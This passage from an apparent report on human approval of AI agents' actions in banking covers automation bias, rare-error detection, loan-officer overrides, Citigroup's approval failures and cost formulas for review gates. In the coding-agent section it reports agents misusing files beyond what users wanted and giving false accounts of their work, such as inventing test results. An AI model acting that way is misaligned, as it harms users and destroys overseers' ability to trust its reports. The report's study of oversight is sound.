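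A larger simulated study, of 223 health professionals, did have such a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely and that wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. The review adds that people defer to the software more when its answer is difficult to check, as it is for a bank reviewer who has to open four systems to verify a release.

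Advice from language models, the type of AI that writes text, shows a similar pattern. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians received a model's list of possible diagnoses for rare blood diseases. Less experienced physicians became significantly more accurate, but specialists did not improve. The gains shrank markedly when the model's answers were biased.

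Doctors can also fail by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases, some with a language model and some with conventional resources only. Those with the model scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

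*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined 1,760 readings in which a radiologist acted as second reader. The second readers missed 45 cancers. The first reader had also missed 32 of these. In the other 13 cases, an AI system had correctly marked the cancer, but the second reader dismissed the mark.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to do harm when the AI was better. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can tell when the AI's advice is wrong.

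A bank may still need a reviewer where the agent is more accurate, because most of these experiments measure average accuracy, while an approval gate exists to prevent a few expensive mistakes. But the results are evidence against making reviewers generally suspicious. At the invented bank, a reviewer who wrongly rejects 2% of the correct releases will hold up four genuine payments a day to catch, on average, at most one bad one.

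### Remedies that researchers have tried

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students. Half of the crews were single students and half were pairs, and each crew received one of three kinds of training. The aid again gave six wrong instructions.

| What the training told students | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Share not followed |
|---|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 | 36% |
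| They must check it | 3.31 | 45% |
| They must check it, and people tend to make errors of omission and commission | 2.59 | 57% |

Explaining the errors worked, with a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation between the first and last rows, which is a good result for some extra instruction. Just telling students to check was not enough, since its small advantage over the ordinary training could be chance. Even with the best training, students followed more than two wrong instructions in six, and they were no better at noticing events that the aid failed to announce.

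Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, but it had no effect. This is discouraging for banks that rely on a box marked "I have checked this payment". Adding a second student made no difference either, even though both students were responsible for monitoring. However, the second student was also doing multiplication problems at the same time, so a colleague with no other task might still help.

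The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and told some of them they were accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so it is unclear whether a bank could produce this feeling by putting a reviewer's name on each approval. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming evidence that was never there. A reviewer could similarly write in good faith that a file looked normal when it did not.

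*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations from the AI do not consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, even though they give the reviewer something to check. The form of the explanation may matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compares several formats in radiology and notes that earlier research mostly measured whether the model's diagnosis was correct, rather than how its explanation affected the doctor's decision.

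Confidence scores have a clearer but limited benefit. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to predict strangers' incomes with help from a model. Participants who saw the model's confidence scores relied on the model more when the scores were high and less when they were low. But their predictions did not become more accurate, because they had little knowledge of their own to use when the scores were low. Similarly, a score of 55% helps a payments reviewer only if they know what to check next.

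General education about AI may help people use it well. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that recent studies suggest language models bring larger benefits when doctors are also trained in AI. This evidence concerns the quality of diagnoses, not the share of wrong recommendations that doctors catch.

None of these remedies deals with the effect of rarity, which has proved hard to reduce. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including slowing responses and having two people search together. The only change that helped was adding short bursts of searches with frequent targets and telling people after each search whether they had been right, but it also caused more false alarms.

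In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread the extra targets through the work instead. Their 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. For half the students, the researchers scattered 50 additional displays, all with a T, among 250 ordinary ones, and pointed out the T after each response. Students found more of the ordinary targets with the additions than without them, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A further experiment used two different target letters and showed that the benefit depended on how often the extra displays contained the same letter. People seem to improve because they come to expect more targets, rather than because they learn from the feedback.

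The equivalent at a bank is a seeded error, a known wrong case that the bank places in a reviewer's queue and blocks from taking effect. A bank can measure a detection rate by adding seeded errors slowly, as Evans and colleagues did, so that the work stays realistic. It would need many more to raise the rate as Becker's group did, because a quarter of all displays in their experiment contained a target. To match that, the invented bank would have to add about 65 wrong releases to its 200 real releases a day, which would raise the cost of review from £600 to £795. The seeded errors would also have to resemble the frauds that the bank faces. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

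In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, people who learned after every case whether they had been right shifted their criterion more than people who received no feedback. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A bank that shows a green tick after each sound approval could therefore be training its reviewers to approve. Feedback summarized at the end of a block of cases had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on such summaries came from one publication.

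*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports success with two other approaches. Motivation that comes from the work itself is useful but hard for a bank to mandate. False feedback typically means telling people they missed targets when they did not, and a bank that did this could no longer use its feedback records to judge reviewers fairly.

### From the laboratory to one wrong case in 200

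In Skitka's first experiment, the aid failed 12 times in about 67 minutes. Dratsch's radiologists, who got wrong advice in 12 of 40 cases, had even more chance than Skitka's students to discover that the machine made mistakes. But a reviewer at the invented bank, who can check 96 payment releases in an eight-hour shift, will see a wrong one only about once every two shifts.

Rarity probably makes the bank's reviewers worse than these experiments suggest, but it is hard to say how much worse. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined had targets in 2% to 5% of cases, and few went below 1%. The bank's rate of 0.5% lies between the two frequencies in the luggage game, where detection was 92% at one and 27% at the other. That range is too wide for planning a department.

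Other differences could favour the bank. Its reviewers do not have to steer an aircraft while they read. They also get little immediate feedback, because the bank usually learns of a wrong release only when the customer complains. This could help them. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on recognising diseased blood cells and matching unfamiliar faces in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback. Comparing a payment with a customer's instruction is more like matching two faces than finding a T among Ls.

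The tasks also differ. The students checked a gauge that was either in the red zone or not, and it was on the same screen as the aid. A bank reviewer has to judge whether a customer really means to pay a builder £4,000, and the evidence may be in another system or missing altogether. The reviewer can therefore fail from lack of knowledge as well as lack of attention, whereas the flight simulations mostly measured attention.

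The radiologists in the mammogram study did worse when they believed that the patients were real, so the study gives little support to the idea that people try harder when real money is at stake.

The effect of spending years as a reviewer is harder to assess, because the experiments last only minutes or hours. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them, and that people who no longer do a task themselves lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the second problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation". Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on a review of other research and ran no new experiment, so they do not estimate the size of the decline.

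The invented bank's 80% detection rate is therefore a reasonable starting figure for a fresh reviewer, but 70% is at least as easy to defend, since both the baggage and the mammogram studies found that rate at a prevalence of 1%. With one wrong release a day and an average loss of £4,000, the lower rate would cost the bank an extra £400 a day. If detection fell to 50%, the bank would lose £2,000 a day on payments that a person had approved.

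## What is known about review in banks and of AI agents

None of the experiments described so far took place in a bank. There is less evidence from banking, and most of it concerns lending, where staff have worked with models' recommendations for years. Almost all the evidence on people who approve AI agents' actions comes from software development.

### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

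The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight stops an AI system from discriminating. The study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), involved 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which an investment turned into 300, and could then repay the lender as much or as little as they liked. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans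 somewhat less strongly.

Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair model's grades, and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference. When the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the generic model as often as the fair one.

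| | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bankers:** average repaid on 100 units lent | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| If they had followed the AI | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| **Recruiters:** average sums solved by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| If they had followed the AI | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

The professionals did about as well as if they had picked applicants at random, with or without AI. They would have earned more by following the AI, though the table probably exaggerates how much more. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues acknowledge in their conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, that they kept no applicants aside for a separate test of the models. The AI was therefore grading people whose results it had already learned from.

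Discrimination still occurred even though the professionals ignored the AI nearly half the time. Without AI, the professionals as a group favoured women and Germans, although the bankers among them showed neither preference. The generic model removed the preference for women and, among male professionals, produced a preference for men. It also lowered the Italians' chances. A recommendation that changes only one choice in twenty can still change the outcome for a group if it always pushes in the same direction. The fair model evened out the treatment of men and women, but German professionals still preferred Germans.

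These overseers could override the AI's advice, as the EU AI Act requires, and they often did. They were given this power to guard against discriminatory advice, but they did not override such advice more often than other advice.

The professionals also had little insight into their own reliance on the AI or into its fairness. Those who said they had relied on it were no more likely to have followed it than those who said they had not, and those given the generic model rated it as fair as the others rated the fair model. A bank should not put much weight on what reviewers say in surveys about how critically they treat the agent's recommendations.

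Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the participants. The interviewees generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

The professionals in the experiment knew six things about each applicant, and nothing in the file could show that a particular recommendation was wrong. But in payment review, someone checking a refund can look up when the customer paid. The bank's reviewers might therefore override more selectively than these professionals did, at least when the evidence is on their screen.

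### Loan officers who can overrule a model

Loan officers often know something that an AI model does not. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. For each application, the company's AI model recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

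The sample covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers lent 27% more than the model recommended, at 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and for about 25 months instead of 17. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, against an estimated 12,109 yuan on the model's terms. But in about 43% of the loans, the officer's changes reduced the profit.

That average gain is weak evidence that the officers judged borrowers better than the model. Nobody can observe what would have happened on the model's terms, so the researchers assumed each borrower would have been just as likely to default. Most of the difference came from the size of the loans, and very few borrowers failed to repay the principal. When nearly everyone repays, lending more raises profits even if the lender cannot tell good borrowers from bad. The researchers say they had too few defaults to test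 whether officers helped to avoid them.

Officers added more value when their notes recorded information that was not easily available to the model, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why the business had been in a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at peak hours or around public holidays. Each of these effects was modest, at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

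In July 2024 the company began to count the quality of an officer's loans, as well as their number, in performance reviews. This is close to what the Financial Stability Board recommends for reviewers of AI. The change partly worked. Hometown ties and pressure to approve did less damage afterwards, but tiredness and distrust of the model did more damage, so better incentives do not remove the need for a manageable workload.

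The company told the researchers that officers rarely reject a loan that the AI has approved. They mostly adjust the loan's terms, or approve a loan that the AI turned down. A reviewer at an approval gate has the opposite job of stopping actions that the AI proposes. The study is therefore weaker evidence about payment releases than its size would suggest.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 428 lenders. These were companies that supply goods and let customers pay later, and all of them used the same platform for credit scores and recommended credit limits. The researchers gave half of them a slider to move a customer's limit up or down. Afterwards, these lenders' departures from the recommended limits grew by 18% more than those of the others.

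The lenders with the slider ended up with customers who paid better and had better credit scores. However, credit risk improved only for private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The slider made no difference to credit risk for other customers, and it made the risk worse where several lenders competed for the same customer, though sales rose. The lenders may have accepted more risk to win business.

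Both studies measure how far people departed from the model, not how often, and neither figure can be converted into a detection rate. In both, people helped when they had information that the model lacked. Someone reviewing a payment release might get such information by telephoning the customer. A reviewer who only rereads the data the agent has already processed is in the same position as the lenders whose customers had public accounts.

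Two other studies give reason not to assume that bank staff override automated recommendations too often or too rarely. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment with a large European savings bank in which a human banker had the final say over the AI's investment advice. The results went against the concern that bankers would override the advice inefficiently. In *Gender and Credit Risk*, Reynal-Querol and Montalvo analysed almost half a million loans and found that female loan officers followed the bank's automated recommendation more often than male officers did. At the same risk score, the women's loans also had a delinquency rate about 15% lower than the men's. Following the recommendation may have helped, but the women may also have differed from the men in other ways.

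### Fraud and money-laundering alerts

Banks have a much older form of mass review. Their software flags suspicious payments, and analysts decide whether to close each alert or take it further. Banks publish very little about how often these analysts are wrong, although their work ought to be the best source of error rates for the invented bank's payment releases.

People in the industry often say that more than nine in ten money-laundering alerts are false. That figure measures the software's accuracy, not the analysts', and it depends on the analysts being right. If an analyst closes an alert about a real money launderer, the bank counts it as a false alarm. The bank may never discover the mistake, since the customer has no reason to complain.

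Fraud is easier to measure because victims usually complain. A bank can count the payments that an analyst released and the customer later reported as fraud, although it will miss fraud that nobody notices. Legitimate payments that analysts blocked are harder to count, since some customers pay another way instead of complaining.

A case against U.S. Bank provides rare evidence of what a review can miss. The bank had limited the number of money-laundering alerts to what its staff could handle. American prosecutors said in 2018 that when employees examined samples of transactions just below the cut-off, between 30% and 80% of them led to a report of suspicious activity. The bank then stopped the tests. These figures cover transactions that the cut-off kept from analysts, so they don't measure the analysts' accuracy. They show that a bank can review carefully and still miss a great deal if it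 chooses what to review by how many staff it has.

### Two approvals that failed at Citigroup

Citigroup, the American bank, has had two well-documented failures of maker-checker, neither involving AI. In August 2020 its subsidiary Citibank was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent almost $900 million, because it also repaid the principal with its own money.

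According to the court that later heard the case, the bank's loan software could process the planned transaction only as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, so staff had to fill in three fields to redirect the principal to an internal account. The maker, a contractor in India, filled in one. A second contractor checked the entry and asked a Citibank manager in Delaware to approve it, noting that the principal was going to the internal account. The manager approved it. All three people believed that one field was enough, although the software's instructions required three.

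The checker then had one more chance. As he released the payment, a warning appeared that money was about to leave the bank, but it did not give the amount. He expected the interest to go out, so he clicked to continue.

The maker discovered the mistake the next morning, during a routine check of the previous day's transactions, but Citibank had already sent the money. Lenders who had received about $500 million refused to return it, and a judge ruled in their favour in February 2021. An appeal court reversed that ruling in September 2022, more than two years after the mistake.

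If two checkers each catch 80% of errors and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. At Citibank the mistakes were not independent, because everyone misunderstood the software in the same way. The manager also relied on the checker's incorrect description of the payment. A fourth person with the same training and description would probably have approved the payment too.

In the second case, which the Financial Times reported in February 2025, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The error happened in April 2024, after four small payments to an account in Brazil got stuck in the bank's systems. An employee entered the payments by hand on a rarely used back-up screen and did not delete the 15 zeros already in the amount field. A second employee, whose job was to check the transaction, approved it for processing the next day.

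A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances about 90 minutes after the credit went through, and the bank reversed it within hours. No money left Citigroup, and the bank said other controls would have stopped any from leaving.

The checker who missed the $81 trillion either didn't look properly or had a screen that made the amount hard to see, and it isn't clear from the newspaper's account which. Lack of knowledge can't explain the mistake, since anybody who had taken in the figure would have stopped. A simple automatic limit would have been more reliable than a second person at catching this error, but it would have needed a very well-chosen threshold to catch the Revlon payment, because banks do sometimes repay loans of that size on a borrower's behalf.

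In both cases, the reviewers approved the instruction, and somebody found the error later by looking at where the money had gone. This is a good reason for a bank to keep checking its ledger even when a person approves every payment.

### How people approve the actions of software agents

Programmers have more experience approving AI agents' actions than bankers do. A coding agent writes and tests software on the user's computer, and many of these agents ask permission before they change a file or run a command, so each request is in effect an approval gate.

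In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Only 158 describe incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without any demonstrated effect. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set and then reviewed its work.

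They counted user review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting programmers call "YOLO mode", for "you only live once". In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. At least six reports belong in both groups. The other causes overlap too. The AI model's mistakes were a contributing cause in 168 reports, and failures in the software meant to run and restrain it contributed in 218 reports.

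The 80 reports are evidence of what can happen when nobody reviews an action, not evidence that people review badly. They also don't show that automatic approval causes more harm than prompts do, because nobody knows how many users had it switched on without incident. People are also more likely to post about a wiped hard drive than about a session without problems.

The 31 reports are closer to a bank's problem. Many prompts show the command the agent is about to run but not what it will do to the user's files. A command to run a set-up program looks routine, but approving it allows any code the program contains to run. The checker at Citibank faced the same difficulty with a warning that left out the amount. In another example, one click approves a long command and turns off prompts for similar ones, so the user also approves actions they have not yet seen.

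The agent's own account cannot safely replace review. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In a further 11% it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. In 40% of the cases where the outcome for the files was known, the user could not recover everything that was lost.

Zhong and colleagues blame the number of prompts as well as their content. Users can face hundreds in one session, which the researchers argue drives them to approve everything. Developers call this "approval fatigue", and Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, warned of it in October 2025.

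Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 93% of permission prompts. In February it had reported that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That may be sensible for code, which a programmer can usually restore from an earlier version, but it would be riskier for payments.

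### Why 93% does not prove carelessness

Suppose two programmers each receive 1,000 prompts, of which 50 are for harmful actions. The first rejects 45 of the harmful actions and 25 harmless ones. The second hardly reads the prompts and rejects 70 at random, which stops three or four of the harmful actions. Both approve 93% of the prompts, but the first programmer's detection rate is 90% and the second's is about 7%.

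To tell them apart, someone has to find out which proposed actions were harmful without relying on the two programmers' decisions. A bank could learn this from a second examination of the same cases or from what later happened to the money. The rejections need checking as well, because a programmer may reject a safe command after changing their mind about the task, which lowers the agent's approval rate even though the agent made no mistake.

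The approval rate also depends on what reaches the reviewer. If a developer stops asking users to approve harmless commands, a larger share of the remaining prompts will be bad ones, and an equally careful user will approve a smaller percentage. A bank that compares approval rates from year to year has to check that the agent, its instructions and the rules for sending cases to review have stayed the same.

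Wrong actions are rarer at the invented bank than in this example, which makes the approval rate even less useful. A reviewer who rejected five of the day's 200 payment releases at random would have almost the same approval rate as one with a detection rate of 80% and 2% false stops, but would let nearly every wrong payment through.

Anthropic faced this problem when it built software to make some of these approval decisions in the user's place. It tested the software on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The software missed 17% of them, though the sample was small. There was no comparable test behind the 93% for human users, so it is impossible to say whether the software does the job better or worse than they do.

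## Deciding which actions need approval first

A reviewer's approval rate depends partly on which cases the bank sends them, so the bank first has to decide which actions need approval. It can decide using a few estimates for each kind of action and some simple arithmetic.

The bank starts by listing each action the agent can take. "Customer service" is too broad an entry because it covers both quoting an overdraft charge and refunding one. For each action, the bank estimates how often the agent gets it wrong, what an error costs, and the recovery share. It then decides whether a person should review every case, and whether the review should come before or after the action.

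Making the estimates is harder than doing the arithmetic. Staff can measure the error rate by checking every action for the first few weeks after launch. For payments, they can estimate the share of money the bank would recover from its record of asking other banks to return money. Complaints alone are a poor source because few customers complain about a refund they should not have received. The estimates also go out of date, so the Financial Stability Board's June draft recommends assessing the risks of each use of AI at the start and again later.

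### When it pays to review every case

Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, s the reviewer's detection rate, and L the loss from a wrong action. A review prevents a loss only if the action is wrong and the reviewer catches it, which happens with probability p·s. The average saving per review is therefore p·s·L.

Against this, the bank has to set the cost of the review, c, and the cost of false stops. If reviewers wrongly reject a share f of the correct actions, and each rejection costs the bank g in extra work and lost goodwill, false stops cost (1 − p)·f·g per case. Leaving aside the cost of delay, reviewing every case before it takes effect pays when

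p·s·L > c + (1 − p)·f·g

The table applies this to the invented bank, with a detection rate of 80% and ignoring false stops.

| Action | Saving per review (p·s·L) | Cost per review | Result a day if staff review every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant payment released | £16.00 | £3 | £2,600 gain |
| Account restricted | £24.00 | £3 | £420 gain |
| Fee refund | £0.20 | £3 | £2,800 loss |
| Customer reply | £0.16 | £3 | £56,800 loss |

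Reviewing an account restriction saves more than reviewing a payment because the agent gets restrictions wrong four times as often, even though a wrong restriction costs less than half as much as a wrong payment. Better reviewers would not change the result for replies, since even a perfect reviewer would save only £0.20 per reply.

The same formula gives a value threshold. If the agent is wrong about large refunds as often as small ones, reviewing a refund saves more than it costs once the loss exceeds c/(p·s), which is £375. A rule that held every refund above £100 would set the threshold too low, because reviewing a £100 refund would save £0.80 on average and cost £3.

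### When the review should come first

With a recovery share of R, reviewing first saves an extra p·s·(1 − R)·L per case compared with reviewing afterwards. But it also delays every action, including the correct ones, at an average cost of d each. Review before the action is better than review after it when

p·s·(1 − R)·L > d

The cost of the review does not appear, because the bank pays it either way. For the invented bank's payments, assume a recovery share of 30% and a delay cost of £1, which covers things like calls from customers asking where their money is.

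| Payment release | Saving from caught mistakes | Cost of review | Cost of delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves it first | £16.00 | £3 | £1 | £12.00 |
| A person reviews it afterwards | £4.80 | £3 | None | £1.80 |

Requiring approval first is better by £10.20 per payment, or £2,040 a day, and it remains better unless the bank can recover about 94% of the money. Approval costs £4 per payment, including the delay, and covers that cost as long as the reviewer catches more than 20% of wrong releases. False stops could matter more. If reviewers reject 2% of correct payments, approval is no longer worthwhile when each false stop costs more than about £600, which is possible if the payment was a deposit on a house.

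The rule assumes that reviewers are equally good before and after the action. They may be better afterwards, when they can see where the money went, as staff did in both Citigroup cases. But even a 95% detection rate would raise the net gain from later review to only £2.70.

Account restrictions, by contrast, are better reviewed afterwards. Suppose a reviewer who checks within the hour can undo 90% of the harm from a wrong restriction. Requiring approval first would then save an extra £2.40 per case. But if a thief takes £4,000 from one account in every hundred while the cases wait for approval, the delay costs an average of £40 per case.

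So the number of cases a person reviews depends on the expected loss, and whether they review a case before or after the action depends on how hard the action is to reverse, weighed against the harm from waiting. A bank can't unsend a letter, but that alone doesn't justify having someone read it before it is sent. A person should review every restriction, even though the bank can lift one in seconds.

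### How far a bank can undo its actions

An instant payment usually reaches the other account within seconds, and the sender cannot cancel it. The bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money, but a fraudster will often have moved it on. The share of the money the bank can recover therefore falls quickly, and the bank may recover far more if it reviews the payment ten minutes later rather than the next morning.

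The value of approval also depends on whose loss the bank counts. In the United Kingdom, the sending bank must usually reimburse a customer whom a fraudster has tricked into making a payment, up to £85,000, and the receiving bank covers half of that. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests that regulators might treat fraud through AI agents in the same way. If this applied to all the invented bank's wrong releases, its average loss would halve to £2,000, and approval would still save £8 for a cost of £4. The average loss across both banks would still be £4,000.

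Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, reports that researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two smaller firms have proposed financial protection for users whose agents lose their money. Such a scheme could fully compensate a customer for a transaction that can't otherwise be reversed. It would reduce the total loss only if it also gave somebody a reason to prevent mistakes.

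Closing an account is harder to undo than restricting one. The bank can reopen a closed account, but by then the customer's wages may have been returned to the employer and bills may have gone unpaid. If the bank has also reported the customer to a shared fraud database, other banks may refuse to open an account for them. Closures are rarely as urgent as restrictions, because a restriction already stops money from leaving. The bank can therefore let the agent restrict an account immediately but require approval before it closes one.

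A bank can reverse a credit refusal by offering the loan a week later, but by then the customer may have lost the house they wanted to buy or borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The bank is also unlikely to discover the mistake, because a person who would have repaid never gets the chance to prove it, whereas a wrongly granted loan eventually shows up in missed payments. Unless the bank re-examines some refusals, its estimate of how often they are wrong will be too low.

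A bank can amend a wrong report to a credit bureau, a company that collects borrowers' payment histories, but the amendment does not reopen decisions that other lenders made while the wrong entry was on file. Requiring approval first adds unusually little delay because lenders typically send these reports in monthly batches. If the agent makes an entry on the 3rd saying that a customer missed a payment, and the file goes out on the 30th, a reviewer can check the entry in between without holding up the file.

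### What a wrong answer cost Air Canada

A statement to a customer becomes harder to undo once the customer acts on it. The standard example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares. The chatbot suggested he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, but employees later told him the airline did not allow this.

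The chatbot's answer gave Moffatt 90 days from the ticket's issue to apply. It also linked to the airline's bereavement policy, which ruled out retroactive applications, as the law firm Lerners explains. Moffatt had not opened the link. Air Canada argued that he had not followed the proper procedure and, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada’s remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation by its*.

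The tribunal found that the airline owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man because its chatbot provided inaccurate* reports that the tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, roughly the difference between what he had paid and the bereavement fare. The decision does not bind courts in other countries, but a bank should not count on a link to the correct policy to excuse a wrong answer.

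If someone had corrected the chatbot's answer before Moffatt bought his ticket, the mistake would have cost almost nothing. The recovery share for a statement therefore depends on how soon the customer will act on it. A customer who asks about next year's savings rates may wait weeks before acting, while one who asks whether a card works abroad may be about to travel and rely on the answer immediately.

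The case is an argument for separating replies by what the customer might do with them. A wrong statement about who qualifies for a payment holiday can lead a customer to miss an instalment, whereas an awkward sentence about opening hours does little harm. The case does not justify having a person approve every reply. At the invented bank's error rate, a wrong reply would have to cost £750 on average before this paid for itself, and even Moffatt's award was smaller.

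### Where averages mislead

Both rules use the average loss, which a bank can badly underestimate if a few mistakes cost far more than the rest. Suppose that 99% of the invented bank's wrong releases cost £1,000 each and the remaining 1% cost £301,000. The average is still £4,000. If the bank makes one wrong release a day and studies the last 100 days, there is a 37% chance that it finds none of the large losses. It would then estimate the average at £1,000 and conclude that approval saves £4 per payment, the same amount that approval costs.

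More data would help, but large losses are rare, and one that threatened the bank itself could do more damage than its share of the average suggests. A fixed limit on the amount the agent can release protects the bank better because it does not require an estimate of the average.

The rules also treat each case as a separate risk, although an agent can repeat one fault thousands of times. Suppose 2,000 of the bank's 20,000 daily replies quote an overdraft charge, and someone enters the wrong charge in the agent's instructions. At £40 a reply, the mistake costs £80,000 in a day, compared with a daily average of £4,000 for all wrong replies. The 0.5% error rate doesn't account for such a fault because it was measured in an ordinary week.

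Averages can also hide harm to vulnerable customers. Wrongly restricting an account may only inconvenience someone who has a second account at another bank, but it can leave a person with only one account unable to buy food. Measuring loss by the compensation the bank pays understates this harm further, because people who are ill or frightened may be the least likely to claim. The bank should instead estimate the harm to the customer. It can also review cases with a known vulnerability first, though it will not know about all of them. In Britain, the financial regulator's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a bank could hardly defend such harm by pointing to a low average loss.

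Legal duties to involve a person take priority over the arithmetic, even when the review costs more than it saves.

### Approving a rule instead of each action

Catching a repeated fault at its source often costs less than looking for it in each reply. The bank could require a person to approve any change to the overdraft charges that the agent quotes. If each approval takes two hours, it costs £72 at the same hourly rate as other reviews. If 1% of changes contain an error that would cost £80,000 before anyone noticed, a reviewer who catches 80% of these errors prevents an average loss of £640 per change. Reviewing the 2,000 replies individually would cost £6,000 a day.

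In general, approving a rule is worthwhile when p·s·N·L exceeds the cost of the approval, where p is now the chance that the rule is wrong and N is the number of cases it would affect before someone found the fault. A long review of a template can therefore be worthwhile because N is large. However, the agent can still misapply an approved template, for example by sending a sentence about overdraft charges to a customer whose account has different terms.

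Asset managers have worked under this kind of approval for decades. Ravi Menon, a former head of Singapore's central bank, pointed out in November 2026 that a family office approves a mandate setting out what an outside manager may do, rather than approving every trade. He argued that AI agents should have limits at least as tight, and that users should never give them standing access to anything where they could do irreversible damage (The Business Times, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, 2026).

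Taken literally, that last condition would rule out sending a letter. A more workable version limits the total damage. Freshfields describes prepaid "AI wallets", which let an agent spend up to a cap without approval of each payment. The customer approves a possible loss of, say, £200 and does not need to predict what the agent will buy. A bank could similarly let its agent refund up to £30,000 a day. The invented bank makes about 1,000 refunds a day on average, so if most are around £25, the cap would cover an ordinary day's refunds but limit the loss from a runaway fault.

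A standing approval also needs a clear scope and an end date. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent sets different approval periods for its coding agent, CodeBuddy. A user's permission to edit files lasts for one session. Permission to run a command can be permanent for a project, but the software can request approval again if a later command looks suspicious, even if it matches the approved pattern. A bank might let its agent release a customer's monthly rent payment without fresh approval, but require approval again if the landlord's account number changes.

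### Singapore's four outcomes

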